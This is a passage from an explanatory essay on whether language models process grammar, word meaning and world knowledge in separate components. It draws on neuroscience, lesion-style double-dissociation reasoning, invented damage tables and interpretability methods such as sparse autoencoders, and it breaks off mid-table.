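# Where language models compute syntax, meaning and world knowledge: separate components or distributed processing

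## The parts of a language model and the three functions in question

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To predict well, it has to respect grammar, use words in their usual senses and complete statements of fact correctly. Linguists, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about whether separate components handle grammar, meaning and world knowledge or the same components handle all three at once. Separate components would be somewhat like the separate regions of the brain that handle sight and hearing. The answer matters to engineers who want to correct a model's factual errors without damaging its grammar, and to anyone who wants to know what a model's explanation of a word is based on.

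### From "The keys on the cabinet" to "are"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a single prediction is enough to show the parts of this design. In standard English, the next verb in the unfinished sentence "The keys on the cabinet" is "are", because it agrees with "keys" and not with the closer, singular noun "cabinet". A program that only counted which words follow which would favour "is", because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are".

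The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The five words of the example are common enough to be one token each. Fragments need not match the meaningful parts of a word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers. Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors, and the vectors also reflect grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes an older system, Word2Vec, in which the step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

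From then on each token has a running vector, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smallest GPT-2, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Because layers add and do not overwrite, the vector that leaves the last layer is a sum:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

Attention heads move information between tokens. The model needs them in the example because it makes its prediction from the stream at the last token, "cabinet", which began as the vector for a singular noun, while the plural subject is three tokens back. At each token, a head computes a query vector, and it computes a key vector (unrelated to the word "keys" in the example) and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results and converts them into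 weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, and another matrix maps the result back into the stream. If a head at "cabinet" puts most of its weight on "keys", it can copy the information that the subject is plural to the token where the model makes its prediction.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Each neuron multiplies the entries of the stream by its input weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a curve that flattens negative values towards zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales a fixed output vector that the neuron adds to the stream. The design doesn't favour either syntax or world knowledge, so a neuron might respond to plural subjects and raise the score of plural verbs, or respond to mentions of France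 and raise the score of French cities.

After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The product is that token's score, and a normalising function turns the scores into probabilities. If x is the final vector at "cabinet" and u the output vector of a token, the preference for the plural verb is

score(are) − score(is) = x · (u(are) − u(is))

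Since x is a sum, this difference splits into one contribution per head and per neuron, apart from a rescaling step just before the product. Researchers can therefore ask which parts of the network produced the "are". The split covers only direct contributions, but an early head may matter mainly through its effect on later layers.

Training repeats this prediction over an enormous body of text and adjusts all the weights a little each time, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Nobody assigns grammatical agreement to one head or French geography to another, so any such specialization is a result of training.

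### Syntax, semantics and world knowledge

Syntax is the arrangement and agreement of words, whatever the words are about. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Agreement applies even to nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", a variation on a famous sentence by Noam Chomsky, which takes "sleep", not "sleeps". Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) report in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that models handle agreement well in several languages, even in such sentences.

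Semantics is the meaning of words and sentences. The meanings of "rose" and "flower," for example, imply that a rose is a flower. The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. "The cat chased the dog" means the same as "It was the dog that the cat chased," but "The dog chased the cat" uses the same words as the first sentence to describe a different event.

World knowledge covers facts that the grammar and vocabulary of a language do not determine. For example, a person could speak flawless English without knowing that Paris is the capital of France, and if France moved its capital to Lyon, English would stay the same.

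Of the three functions, meaning and world knowledge are the hardest to separate. Someone who thinks a tomato is a vegetable may misunderstand the word or lack a fact. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish the meaning that comes from words and their combinations from general conceptual knowledge, which a person can also apply to a picture. Even so, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, find no consensus on which meanings a learner could pick up from patterns of word use alone. Ordinary predictions also draw on all three functions together. To continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model needs a suitable kind of phrase, the sense of "capital" that concerns cities rather than money, and the fact that Paris is the capital.

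### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues use a broader division, between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, which includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, that verbs agree with their subjects, and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is the use of language in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it changes, and working out what other people think and want. Syntax and the meanings of words and sentences belong to formal competence, and world knowledge belongs to functional competence.

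The division was meant to correct two mistaken inferences. People tend to assume that a fluent system can think, and that a system that makes foolish errors is no good as a model of language. In the evidence available in 2024, models were fluent but still reasoned poorly on some tasks. A model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears scored 86% on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, against 89% for people. GPT-4 still failed at arithmetic with large numbers. One finding was that models recognised the correct form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax improves, the semantics improves too.

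Mahowald and colleagues used this gap to argue for modularity, meaning separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence. Their main reason was that the human brain, in their reading, separates the two. They also argued from engineering that a language model that translates a question into code and passes the code to a solver does not have to do the logic itself, and that a separate store of facts would be easier to update than facts spread through a network's weights. Designers could build the separation in or train the model so that it emerges. They did not claim that modules are necessary, since a system without them could in principle behave in the same way.

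Models have since improved greatly, and the arithmetic and multi-step logic problems used to support the case in 2024 no longer mark the limit of the best systems. Better scores do not reveal how models are organised internally, because the gains came from several sources at once, including larger models, training in step-by-step reasoning and access to outside tools such as code interpreters. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) explains why the internal organisation matters. If models do not separate formal and functional competence, separating them may require new architectures or training methods. If models that struggled with functional tasks had already separated the two, separation was not enough to fix the weakness.

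### The human language network

The core language network, as Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) call it in *The language network as a natural kind*, is a set of brain areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Combined, these areas would be about the size of a strawberry, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*. Researchers find the network in each person with a "localizer" task, in which the person reads sentences and then lists of pronounceable nonwords in a scanner. The areas that respond more to the sentences form the network.

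Within this network, the same tissue seems to process both grammar and word meaning. *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network* (Shain, Kean and colleagues) analyzed each person's brain scans separately, because averaging across differently shaped brains can blur the boundaries between areas. It found sensitivity to both syntax and semantics throughout the network. *Neuroscience of Syntax* (Fedorenko, 2025) concludes that no language area selectively supports syntax.

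Formal reasoning seems to depend little on the brain's language network. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned volunteers' brains while they solved syllogisms of varying difficulty and number puzzles that required working out a hidden rule. Sentences raised the language network's signal by about 1.55 percent over nonwords. Working out a rule raised it by only 0.26 percent over applying a known one, and hard syllogisms raised it no more than easy ones. The network did respond to syllogisms in general, as expected, since a reader has to parse them before reasoning about them. The same team tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin", but one solved 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, in line with healthy controls. Two patients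 is a small sample, but aphasia this severe is rare, and milder cases would be a weaker test because those patients might still reason with what remains of their language areas.

World knowledge is also partly separate from language in the brain. Mahowald and colleagues describe how patients with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can still speak but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures. Together with the evidence from aphasia, this is close to a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms one function and damage to another part harms the other. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue for a double dissociation between language and thought in general. Casto and colleagues add that the language network responds as strongly to well-formed nonsense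 as to plausible sentences. They hypothesize that the network builds a shallow meaning and exports it to other regions, which connect it to knowledge of people, objects and places.

If this view also holds for language models, syntax and word meaning should share components, and world knowledge should be in different ones. Both parts of this view have critics.

Matchin (2023), in *Lexico-semantics obscures lexical syntax*, disputes the claim that grammar and word meaning overlap in the brain. Experiments that try to vary meaning alone do it by changing words, for instance by following "The protestor quoted the leader" with "The striker cited the chief". But words have grammatical properties as well as meanings, so a region that handled only syntax would respond to the change too. The objection is sound, but it only makes the overlap ambiguous and doesn't show that a separate region for syntax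 exists. Matchin turns to patients with brain damage for that evidence. *Lesion-symptom Mapping of Acceptability Judgments in Chronic Poststroke Aphasia* links poor judgements of grammaticality to damage in the posterior temporal lobe and not to Broca's area, the frontal region that textbooks long associated with grammar. Yet *Syntactic and semantic specialization in 9- to 10-year-old children*, a scanning study of 64 children, found sensitivity to syntax but not to meaning only in part of Broca's area, so the two studies point to different sites for syntax.

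A larger comparison suggests that the dispute depends partly on whether "semantics" means using meanings in context, which overlaps with grammar in the brain, or storing them, which does not. Chang, Jefferies and Jackson (2026), in *Syntactic processing engages the semantic control network*, pooled 66 experiments on demanding syntax and 82 on semantic control, the selection of the meaning that fits a context. To limit the confusion of grammar with meaning, they left out studies that compared sentences with word lists. The two sets of experiments overlapped across some 12,300 cubic millimetres of the left frontal lobe and nearby areas, and only 32 cubic millimetres were more strongly associated with syntax. The areas that store meanings, in the anterior temporal lobes, did not respond reliably to demanding syntax.

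Other critics reject the idea of a language network. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) call the localizer circular because it defines language areas by their response to language and then tests the same areas for selectivity. They add that averaging over many kinds of linguistic processing hides activity across the whole brain. Circularity seems to me too strong a charge as a general objection.

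The localizer only selects which tissue to examine, and separate scans measure whether that tissue also responds to logic or arithmetic. The objection about averaging is stronger, because a region that looks uniform may contain smaller populations of cells with different functions, and Fedorenko allows that selectivity for syntax could exist at that scale. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) searched whole-brain scans of 772 people and found 17 areas outside the core that respond to both written and spoken language. Most were selective for language when compared with a demanding spatial memory task, and the extended language-selective network took up less than 5% of the grey matter. Their search also relied on the localizer, so it will not persuade those who reject that method.

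*Brain function in language and associated networks* argues that autistic children with little or no spoken language never reach normal comprehension of meaning, even on non-verbal tests. This bears on whether thought needs language to develop. It is compatible with the aphasia results, which concern adults who learned to reason before they lost their language.

### Modular, distributed and superposed

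A module in a language model is a set of units whose removal harms one function and leaves the others largely intact. A unit is whatever a study treats as the smallest part, such as a neuron or an attention head. If deleting 200 neurons made a model write "The keys on the cabinet is", but it still named Paris as the capital of France and recognised paraphrases, those neurons would form a module for subject-verb agreement.

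A function is distributed when many units perform it together and none of them is dedicated to it. Being spread across layers does not by itself make a function distributed, because the 200 neurons could be scattered over all twelve layers and still be a module if they did little else.

Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features share neurons. One neuron might be active for both plural subjects and European capitals. Deleting it would damage both grammar and geography, although the model could still represent the two as different directions in activation space. Fedorenko holds that in modern language models the same units process word meanings and build sentence representations. With superposition, this could be true of neurons even if the two functions use different directions.

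### Two kinds of stated meaning

A language model also produces statements about meaning. Some explain what a word means in a sentence. If a user asks what "bank" means in "She sat on the bank and watched the boats", the model may answer that it is the side of a river. Others explain the model's own output. If a user asks why it wrote "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", the model may reply that the subject, "keys", is plural. If the user asks what it meant by "bank" in a sentence it wrote, it may again answer that it is the side of a river.

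The model generates both token by token, through the same layers as any other text, but they need different checks. A dictionary or a competent speaker can confirm the gloss. The explanation of "are" is correct as English grammar, but a model could produce it from the many grammar lessons in its training text whether or not its own preference for "are" depended on "keys" being plural. To test whether the explanation describes the model, a researcher has to examine what the heads and neurons contributed to the score.

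## Deciding what would count as separation

To show that a language model has a module, a researcher needs to find a pattern of impairment that a single shared system would be unlikely to produce. Neuropsychologists had the same problem with brain-injured patients, and language model researchers have borrowed their methods. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), for example, removes parts of models and sorts the resulting errors into categories from the study of aphasia.

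### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, damage harms one function and spares another. Suppose a researcher removes 200 neurons from a model, and it can no longer name capitals but still makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Those neurons might store facts, or naming capitals might be easier to disrupt, so that any damage of this size would harm it. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't imply two reading systems, because rare words are harder to read.

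In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stricter test, which requires a second injury, at a different site, with the reverse effect. The two results together are called a double dissociation. If removing another 200 neurons harms agreement and spares capitals, the greater difficulty of capitals is no longer enough to explain both results.

### A worked damage table

Suppose a researcher picks set A because its units respond to agreement and set B because its units respond to capital cities. She removes each set in turn and tests the model on new sentences. Removing any units may do some harm, so she also removes many random sets of the same size and averages the results. The two tables below use invented numbers to show the percentage of correct answers.

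| Units removed | Agreement | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 |
| Set A | 61 | 91 |
| Set B | 93 | 58 |
| Random set | 94 | 92 |

This table supports separation. Set A costs the model 35 points on agreement and 3 on capitals, set B costs it 3 and 36, and a random set costs it 2 on each. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, condense such a table into a double dissociation index:

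index = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop (or zero, if the result is negative)

Here the index is 35 − 3 = 32 points, or 0.32 on their scale, where 1 is a perfect dissociation. The formula leaves out the random baseline, so a researcher has to report that separately.

The next table shows only that one function is fragile.

| Units removed | Agreement | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 |
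| Set A | 92 | 60 |
| Set B | 90 | 55 |
| Random set | 93 | 63 |

Removing only set B lowers the capitals score by 39 points and the agreement score by 6. That difference isn't enough to show a module for facts, because removing a random set lowers the capitals score by nearly as much. The index is zero because removing set A, which should have harmed agreement, lowers the agreement score by 4 points and the capitals score by 34.

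Even two opposite dissociations can arise in a single system. Suppose the model scores 90 on agreement and 70 on capitals without set A, and 30 and 50 without set B. Set A seems to matter more for capitals and set B for agreement. But the model is worse at both tasks without set B, so removing set B may just do more damage to a single system, in which agreement is barely affected by light damage and then drops sharply, while capitals decline steadily. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out, the researcher has to compare the scores down each column and find that removing set A leaves the model worse than removing set B does on one task and better on the other, as in the first table. An index above zero guarantees this.

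Removing random units, the baseline for comparison, can also lower accuracy noticeably. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by 7.61% on average, while removing a random 1% lowered it by 1.68%.

### Double dissociations in networks without modules

In 1995 David Plaut reported a double dissociation in a small neural network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. The network represented concrete words with more features of meaning than abstract words. Removing 20% of the connections that produced a first approximation of a word's meaning made the network much worse at reading abstract words than concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections that refined this approximation impaired its reading of concrete words more. Every connection took part in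 reading both kinds of word, but the network relied more on the refining step for concrete words because their meanings had more features. Two patients had shown a similar contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the two groups of connections did contribute differently to concrete and abstract words, and that the dispute is mostly about whether to call them modules. The distinction still matters for a language model, because an engineer who wants to edit facts needs units that grammar doesn't depend on. One way to check is to remove more of the connections or units in question. If Plaut had cut all the connections behind the first approximation, the network could not have read any word of either kind. If a language model had a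 real module for capital cities, removing all of it would leave grammatical agreement intact.

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, went further and produced double dissociations without targeting different sites. They trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses, then damaged it 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. Most lesions did moderate harm. A few spared irregular nouns and harmed regular verbs, and a few did the reverse. They conclude that such pairs come from the tails of a bell curve, and that anyone who examines enough damaged networks or patients will find them. Their evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the network could form the plurals of only 20 irregular nouns before the damage, so losing one lowered its score by five points.

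A later version by Plunkett and Bandelow, which Davies describes, used a better-trained network and stricter criteria. A function counted as spared if it kept at least 95% of its original score, and as impaired if it kept 50% or less. Of 13,720 random lesions, 126 spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one did the opposite. Double dissociation is therefore possible without modules, but it was very rare in this network. Davies estimates the chance that two randomly drawn lesions form an opposite pair at about 1.3 in a million.

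For Davies, a double dissociation was never a proof. It is evidence that shifts the odds between two theories, as Bayes' theorem describes:

P(two systems | DD) / P(one system | DD) = [P(DD | two systems) / P(DD | one system)] × [P(two systems) / P(one system)]

A double dissociation (DD) favours two systems if two systems would produce it more often than one would, though strong earlier evidence for one system could still outweigh it. Chater is more sceptical and holds that double dissociation cannot be relied on as a general principle to reveal structure, so each case must be judged on its merits.

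Network size also matters. Bullinaria found that in small networks a single connection can carry so much of the output that it acts as a module. When he and Chater enlarged their networks, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, with regular items always more robust than irregular ones. However, common irregular items and rare regular ones could still dissociate in both directions without modules, because frequency protects the irregular items and regularity protects the rare ones.

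Language models are far larger than any of these networks, and researchers can run experiments on them that neurologists cannot run on patients. They can select units using one set of sentences and test them on another. They can also repeat the random removal a thousand times and count how often the pattern appears by chance. They always know where the damage is, and Plunkett and Bandelow agree that this strengthens the inference when the two lesions do not overlap. Plaut's problem remains, however, because two overlapping functions may still depend on the same units to different degrees.

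### Test sentences and what they hold constant

The quality of a damage table depends on its test sentences. Researchers use several kinds of material to try to vary one function while holding the others constant. The first two examples below come from *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* and the others from *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026).

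| Material | Example | Held constant | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "The keys on the cabinet" / "The key on the cabinet" | All other words | Number of the subject, and so the verb |
| Nonsense word, real grammar | "First, there was one trult. Now there are two", to be continued with "trults" | Rule for plurals | Familiar noun replaced by an invented one |
| Part-of-speech template | "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" / "A clever fox hid behind a bush" | Order of nouns, verbs and other word classes | Words and meaning |
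| Paraphrase | "We must carefully observe the rules" / "The rules must be followed with care" | Meaning, approximately | Sentence structure and some words |
| Translation | "We must carefully observe the rules" / "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" | Meaning, approximately | Nearly all words |

Minimal pairs offer the tightest control, and they work for facts as well as grammar. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in "France, whose capital," should change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". This swap is less tightly controlled than a grammatical one, because it also changes the model's other associations with the country.

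Sentences with nonsense words test whether a model can apply a rule to a noun it has never encountered. These sentences still carry some meaning, because the model has to use the ordinary words "one" and "two". Unlike these sentences, plain lists of nonwords have neither grammar nor meaning, so units that respond more to real sentences than to the lists may be responding to syntax, to meaning or to both.

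Sentences with the same part-of-speech template can have different structures. In one example from Acevedo and colleagues, "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words modify "ate". Another of their sentences, "I liked the twist in the plot", has the same sequence of word classes, but its last three words modify "the twist". The researchers checked examples of all their templates by hand and found that most templates had a single structure in practice.

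The main problem with paraphrases is that they reuse words. Translations avoid this, but they can share the original's syntax. The Spanish sentence in the table, for example, follows the English almost word for word. Acevedo and colleagues used six languages, including Turkish and German, which put the main verb of this sentence at the end.

### Vocabulary, templates, difficulty and answer format

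When test sentences share vocabulary, a part of the model that seems to match meanings may only be matching words. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases often have many tokens in common. Their sentences with shared grammar can also share words and a topic. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" both contain "through", "their" and "when", and both are about animals. Saha and colleagues measured overlap by counting only identical tokens in identical positions, which misses a shared word that has moved by one place. A useful control is a pair such as "The cat chased the dog" and "The dog chased the cat", which a measure of sentence meaning should tell apart.

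Differences in prompt wording can also look like differences in function. If every test of world knowledge has the form "The capital of France is" and every test of grammar is the beginning of a story, units that seem to store facts may only be responding to the form. Researchers can check for this by testing different functions in the same frame, such as "The capital of France is" and "The plural of mouse is", and by asking for the same fact in several ways. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* adds two tasks without ordinary language, sums such as "25 + 3 =" and the repetition of random tokens, which help to check whether tasks share parts of the model only because they are all written in English.

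Difficulty is harder to equalise, partly because it depends on how the researcher scores the answers. In the same study, agreement counted as correct if the model gave the right verb forms more probability than the wrong ones, whereas a capital had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. That scoring was good enough to check that the intact models could do the tasks, but it would bias a damage table. Suppose damage pushes both "are" and "Paris" from first place to third. The model still passes the agreement test if "is" ranks below "are", but it fails the capitals test. Researchers can avoid this bias by making both tasks a choice between two answers and matching them for word frequency and pre-damage accuracy.

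*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a double dissociation based on two different measures, but the result does not isolate a second function. Changing the length of a model's internal vectors lowered agreement accuracy by 20.4%, while an equally large change in their direction lowered it by only 1.6%. Changing direction raised the model's loss, its overall error in predicting the next token, far more than changing length did. However, loss and accuracy have no common scale, and loss already includes errors of grammar.

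### "Roses are a type of flower"

A researcher has to decide which column each test belongs in before filling in a damage table. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* classifies completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower" as a test of word meaning, and completing "France, whose capital," as a test of world knowledge. This is reasonable because being a flower is part of what "rose" means, while the meaning of "France" doesn't specify its capital.

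Other sentences of the same form are less clear. "Whales are a type of mammal" looks like a fact of biology, because people used the word "whale" competently for centuries while believing that whales were fish. A test set built from such sentences will probably contain some that test word meaning and others that test world knowledge.

This choice can reverse the conclusion even when the model and the measurements stay the same. Suppose that in the first invented table, removing set B also lowers accuracy on "Roses are a type of" from 95% to 60%. If the sentence tests word meaning, removing set B harms two functions, so set B is not a module for world knowledge. But if it tests world knowledge, only one function is harmed, and the case for a module becomes stronger.

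Something similar happens with real results. When the researchers compared which connections each task used, the rose task grouped with tasks about keeping track of people and objects, which count as functional. When they tested how well the parts used for one task could perform another, it grouped with the grammar tasks. If the rose task were reclassified as knowledge, the second measure would therefore no longer cleanly separate formal tasks from functional ones.

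Studies that use paraphrases or translations avoid the choice between word meaning and world knowledge by merging them. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" share both a meaning and a fact, so a study that contrasts paraphrases with part-of-speech templates separates grammatical form from everything else a sentence conveys. It cannot show whether the two are separate from each other within that remainder. Researchers need a different test for each to show that, and they need to report results for hard-to-classify sentences separately.

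## Choosing the unit to test, from single neurons to weight components

The conclusion drawn from a damage table depends on the unit the researcher chooses. Neurons are the obvious choice because the architecture already separates them, but two functions can share every neuron and still be easy to separate using a different unit.

### Two functions on two neurons

Suppose a tiny network stores two things about a sentence. The number a is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and b is 1 if the sentence is about France and −1 if it is about Italy. Two neurons hold these numbers in mixed form:

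neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2

neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2

The rest of the network recovers them by adding and subtracting:

a = (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2

b = (neuron 1 − neuron 2)/√2

The network then chooses "are" or "is" by the sign of a, and "Paris" or "Rome" by the sign of b. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, the network gets (a − b)/2 instead of a, and (b − a)/2 instead of b. Both still have the right sign when a and b differ, but when a and b are equal, both are zero and the network has to guess. If all four combinations are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 75% on both tasks. Removing neuron 2 instead lowers accuracy by the same amount.

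The researcher can also remove a direction. The activities of the two neurons give a point in a plane, and a and b are that point's coordinates on axes turned by 45 degrees (apart from a flipped sign). To remove a, she subtracts a/√2 from each neuron's activity, which leaves b/√2 and −b/√2. The network can still recover b perfectly from these values.

| Removed | Agreement | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
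| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Neuron 1 | 75 | 75 |
| Neuron 2 | 75 | 75 |
| Direction of a | 50 | 100 |
| Direction of b | 100 | 50 |

The double dissociation index is 0 for the neurons and 0.50 for the directions, so the code is distributed over neurons but modular over directions. Saha and colleagues point out that a rotation can spread two functions over every neuron of a large network in the same way and still leave the functions separate.

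### Sorting neurons into groups

One alternative to testing single neurons is to look for groups of them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did this without choosing the functions in advance. They ran texts through three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each text compared with its own average. An algorithm then sorted the neurons and the texts together into a fixed number of modules, so as to maximise

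score = mean activation within modules × balance of module sizes

The second factor stops the algorithm from putting nearly everything into one module. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the module that raises the score most, then does the same with each text. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes module.

The resulting modules matched topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. When the researchers asked for 20 modules instead of 10, a module for algorithmic programming split into narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. In the largest model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of each of 10 modules identified a text's category 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best standard clustering method.

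These modules are weak evidence on whether grammar is separate from meaning. Yu and colleagues assign every neuron to exactly one module, so their method would produce non-overlapping modules in any network. The method is also poorly suited to finding syntax. Texts on every topic need subject-verb agreement, so a neuron that helps with agreement will not stand out for any group of texts, yet the algorithm must still assign it to a module. The evidence for the modules is that their neurons are active together, which doesn't show that removing a module would harm one function and spare the others. Grouping neurons also wouldn't separate the two functions in the two-neuron code above, because each neuron carries both.

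### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The two-neuron network has as many neurons as functions, so rotating the axes separates the functions completely. Complete separation is impossible under superposition, because there are more features than axes. Three features in a plane can be at most 120 degrees apart from each other. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each feature at full strength registers as −0.5 on the other two. This interference is weaker in a space with hundreds of dimensions, which has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. It is weaker still if only a few features are active at once.

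A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to recover such features from a language model's activations. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x ≈ W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers call this direction a feature. In a common version, training minimises the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and they can remove it from the model much as the researcher above removed *a*. Whether a feature is anything like a concept is a separate question for theories of meaning.

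Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has. Some autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 have about 32,000 features, and others have about 128,000. In a larger autoencoder, several narrow features often replace one broad one. Two tasks that share a broad feature in the smaller autoencoder may therefore share none in the larger one, although the language model hasn't changed.

### Neurons that respond to a shared word

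Researchers often treat a neuron that responds to apparently unrelated things as evidence of superposition, but some of these neurons may just respond to a word. A neuron that is active for both the lender and riverside senses of "bank" might store two compressed concepts, or it might detect the word "bank".

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They used 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, MLP activations were more similar when two sentences used the same word in different senses than when they used different words with the same sense. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the first kind of pair and 0.076 for the second.

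Sparse autoencoders did not solve the problem, since between 18% and 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word failed to distinguish its senses. Quadrupling the number of features in GPT-2's autoencoder made little difference. One feature failed to distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". It is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly be identifying any particular word, although Ait Hou and Hwa interpret it as encoding word form.

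Correcting for word identity lowers estimates of superposition only modestly. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied this correction to a standard measure, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons previously classified as responding to several concepts lost that label. They regard this as a lower bound and don't deny that superposition exists. They also measured activations at the ambiguous word itself, and GPT-2 processes text from left to right. In "The bank of the river", it processes "bank" before "river", so no neuron's activation at "bank" can indicate which sense is meant.

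They also removed neurons that preferred one sense of a word. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Removing the neurons for the second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. The reverse test was less convincing because removing the neurons for the first sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense, while removing random neurons lowered it by a similar amount, 0.64.

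If the sentences used to test syntax and semantics share words, shared neurons are weak evidence of shared processing.

### Rotating, stretching and shearing the axes

Saha and colleagues look for separate directions by training a matrix Q. It converts a network's activation vector h into a new vector of the same length, which they divide into three blocks:

Qh = [block for function A, block for function B, remainder]

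The remainder is needed because a network's activations contain much more than any two functions. The researchers compare three families of matrices, each including the one before it.

| Map | What it may do | What success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the neurons | The functions use different neurons |
| Orthogonal | Also rotate and reflect | The functions use perpendicular directions |
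| Bounded invertible | Also stretch and shear, within a limit | The functions use different directions, possibly at an oblique angle |

An orthogonal map is enough to separate the two functions in the two-neuron example, but it would not be if neuron 1 held a + b/2 and neuron 2 held (√3/2)b. The functions would then lie along directions 60 degrees apart. No rotation can put a on one axis and b on the other, but a shear can, because a = neuron 1 − neuron 2/√3.

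The third family limits the map's condition number, which is its largest stretch factor divided by its smallest. The condition number is 1 for a rotation and about 1.7 for the 60-degree example. It has to be about 115 to separate two equal-length vectors that are only one degree apart. Without a limit, a map could magnify a tiny difference until it looked like two separate functions.

The clearest results come from recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry their state forward. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 simple tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks with nothing in common, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They trained Q, an invertible transformation of the state vector, so that a simple readout from each block of the transformed vector could produce the correct answers for its task. To test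 this, they set one block to zero at every time step, converted the vector back with the inverse of Q, let the network continue and counted its errors on new trials.

In networks whose units used the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, only 30% of units strongly favoured one of the two tasks. Removing selected units gave a dissociation index of 0.00, and the best permutation that training found gave 0.08. The index rose to 0.37 with an orthogonal map and 0.47 with an invertible one. In networks with softplus units, which flatten negative values towards zero, 74% of units favoured one task, and removing selected units gave an index of 0.59. The orthogonal map raised this to 0.73, but the invertible map reached only 0.70. Every orthogonal map is also invertible, so training must have missed the best invertible map, and a low index may therefore result from the search rather than the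 network.

Several controls suggest that the maps did not create the separation. When one task was a delayed version of the other, so that both needed the same comparison, the index never exceeded 0.052. A second experiment used ten networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, with the following average accuracy (in percent):

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 87 |
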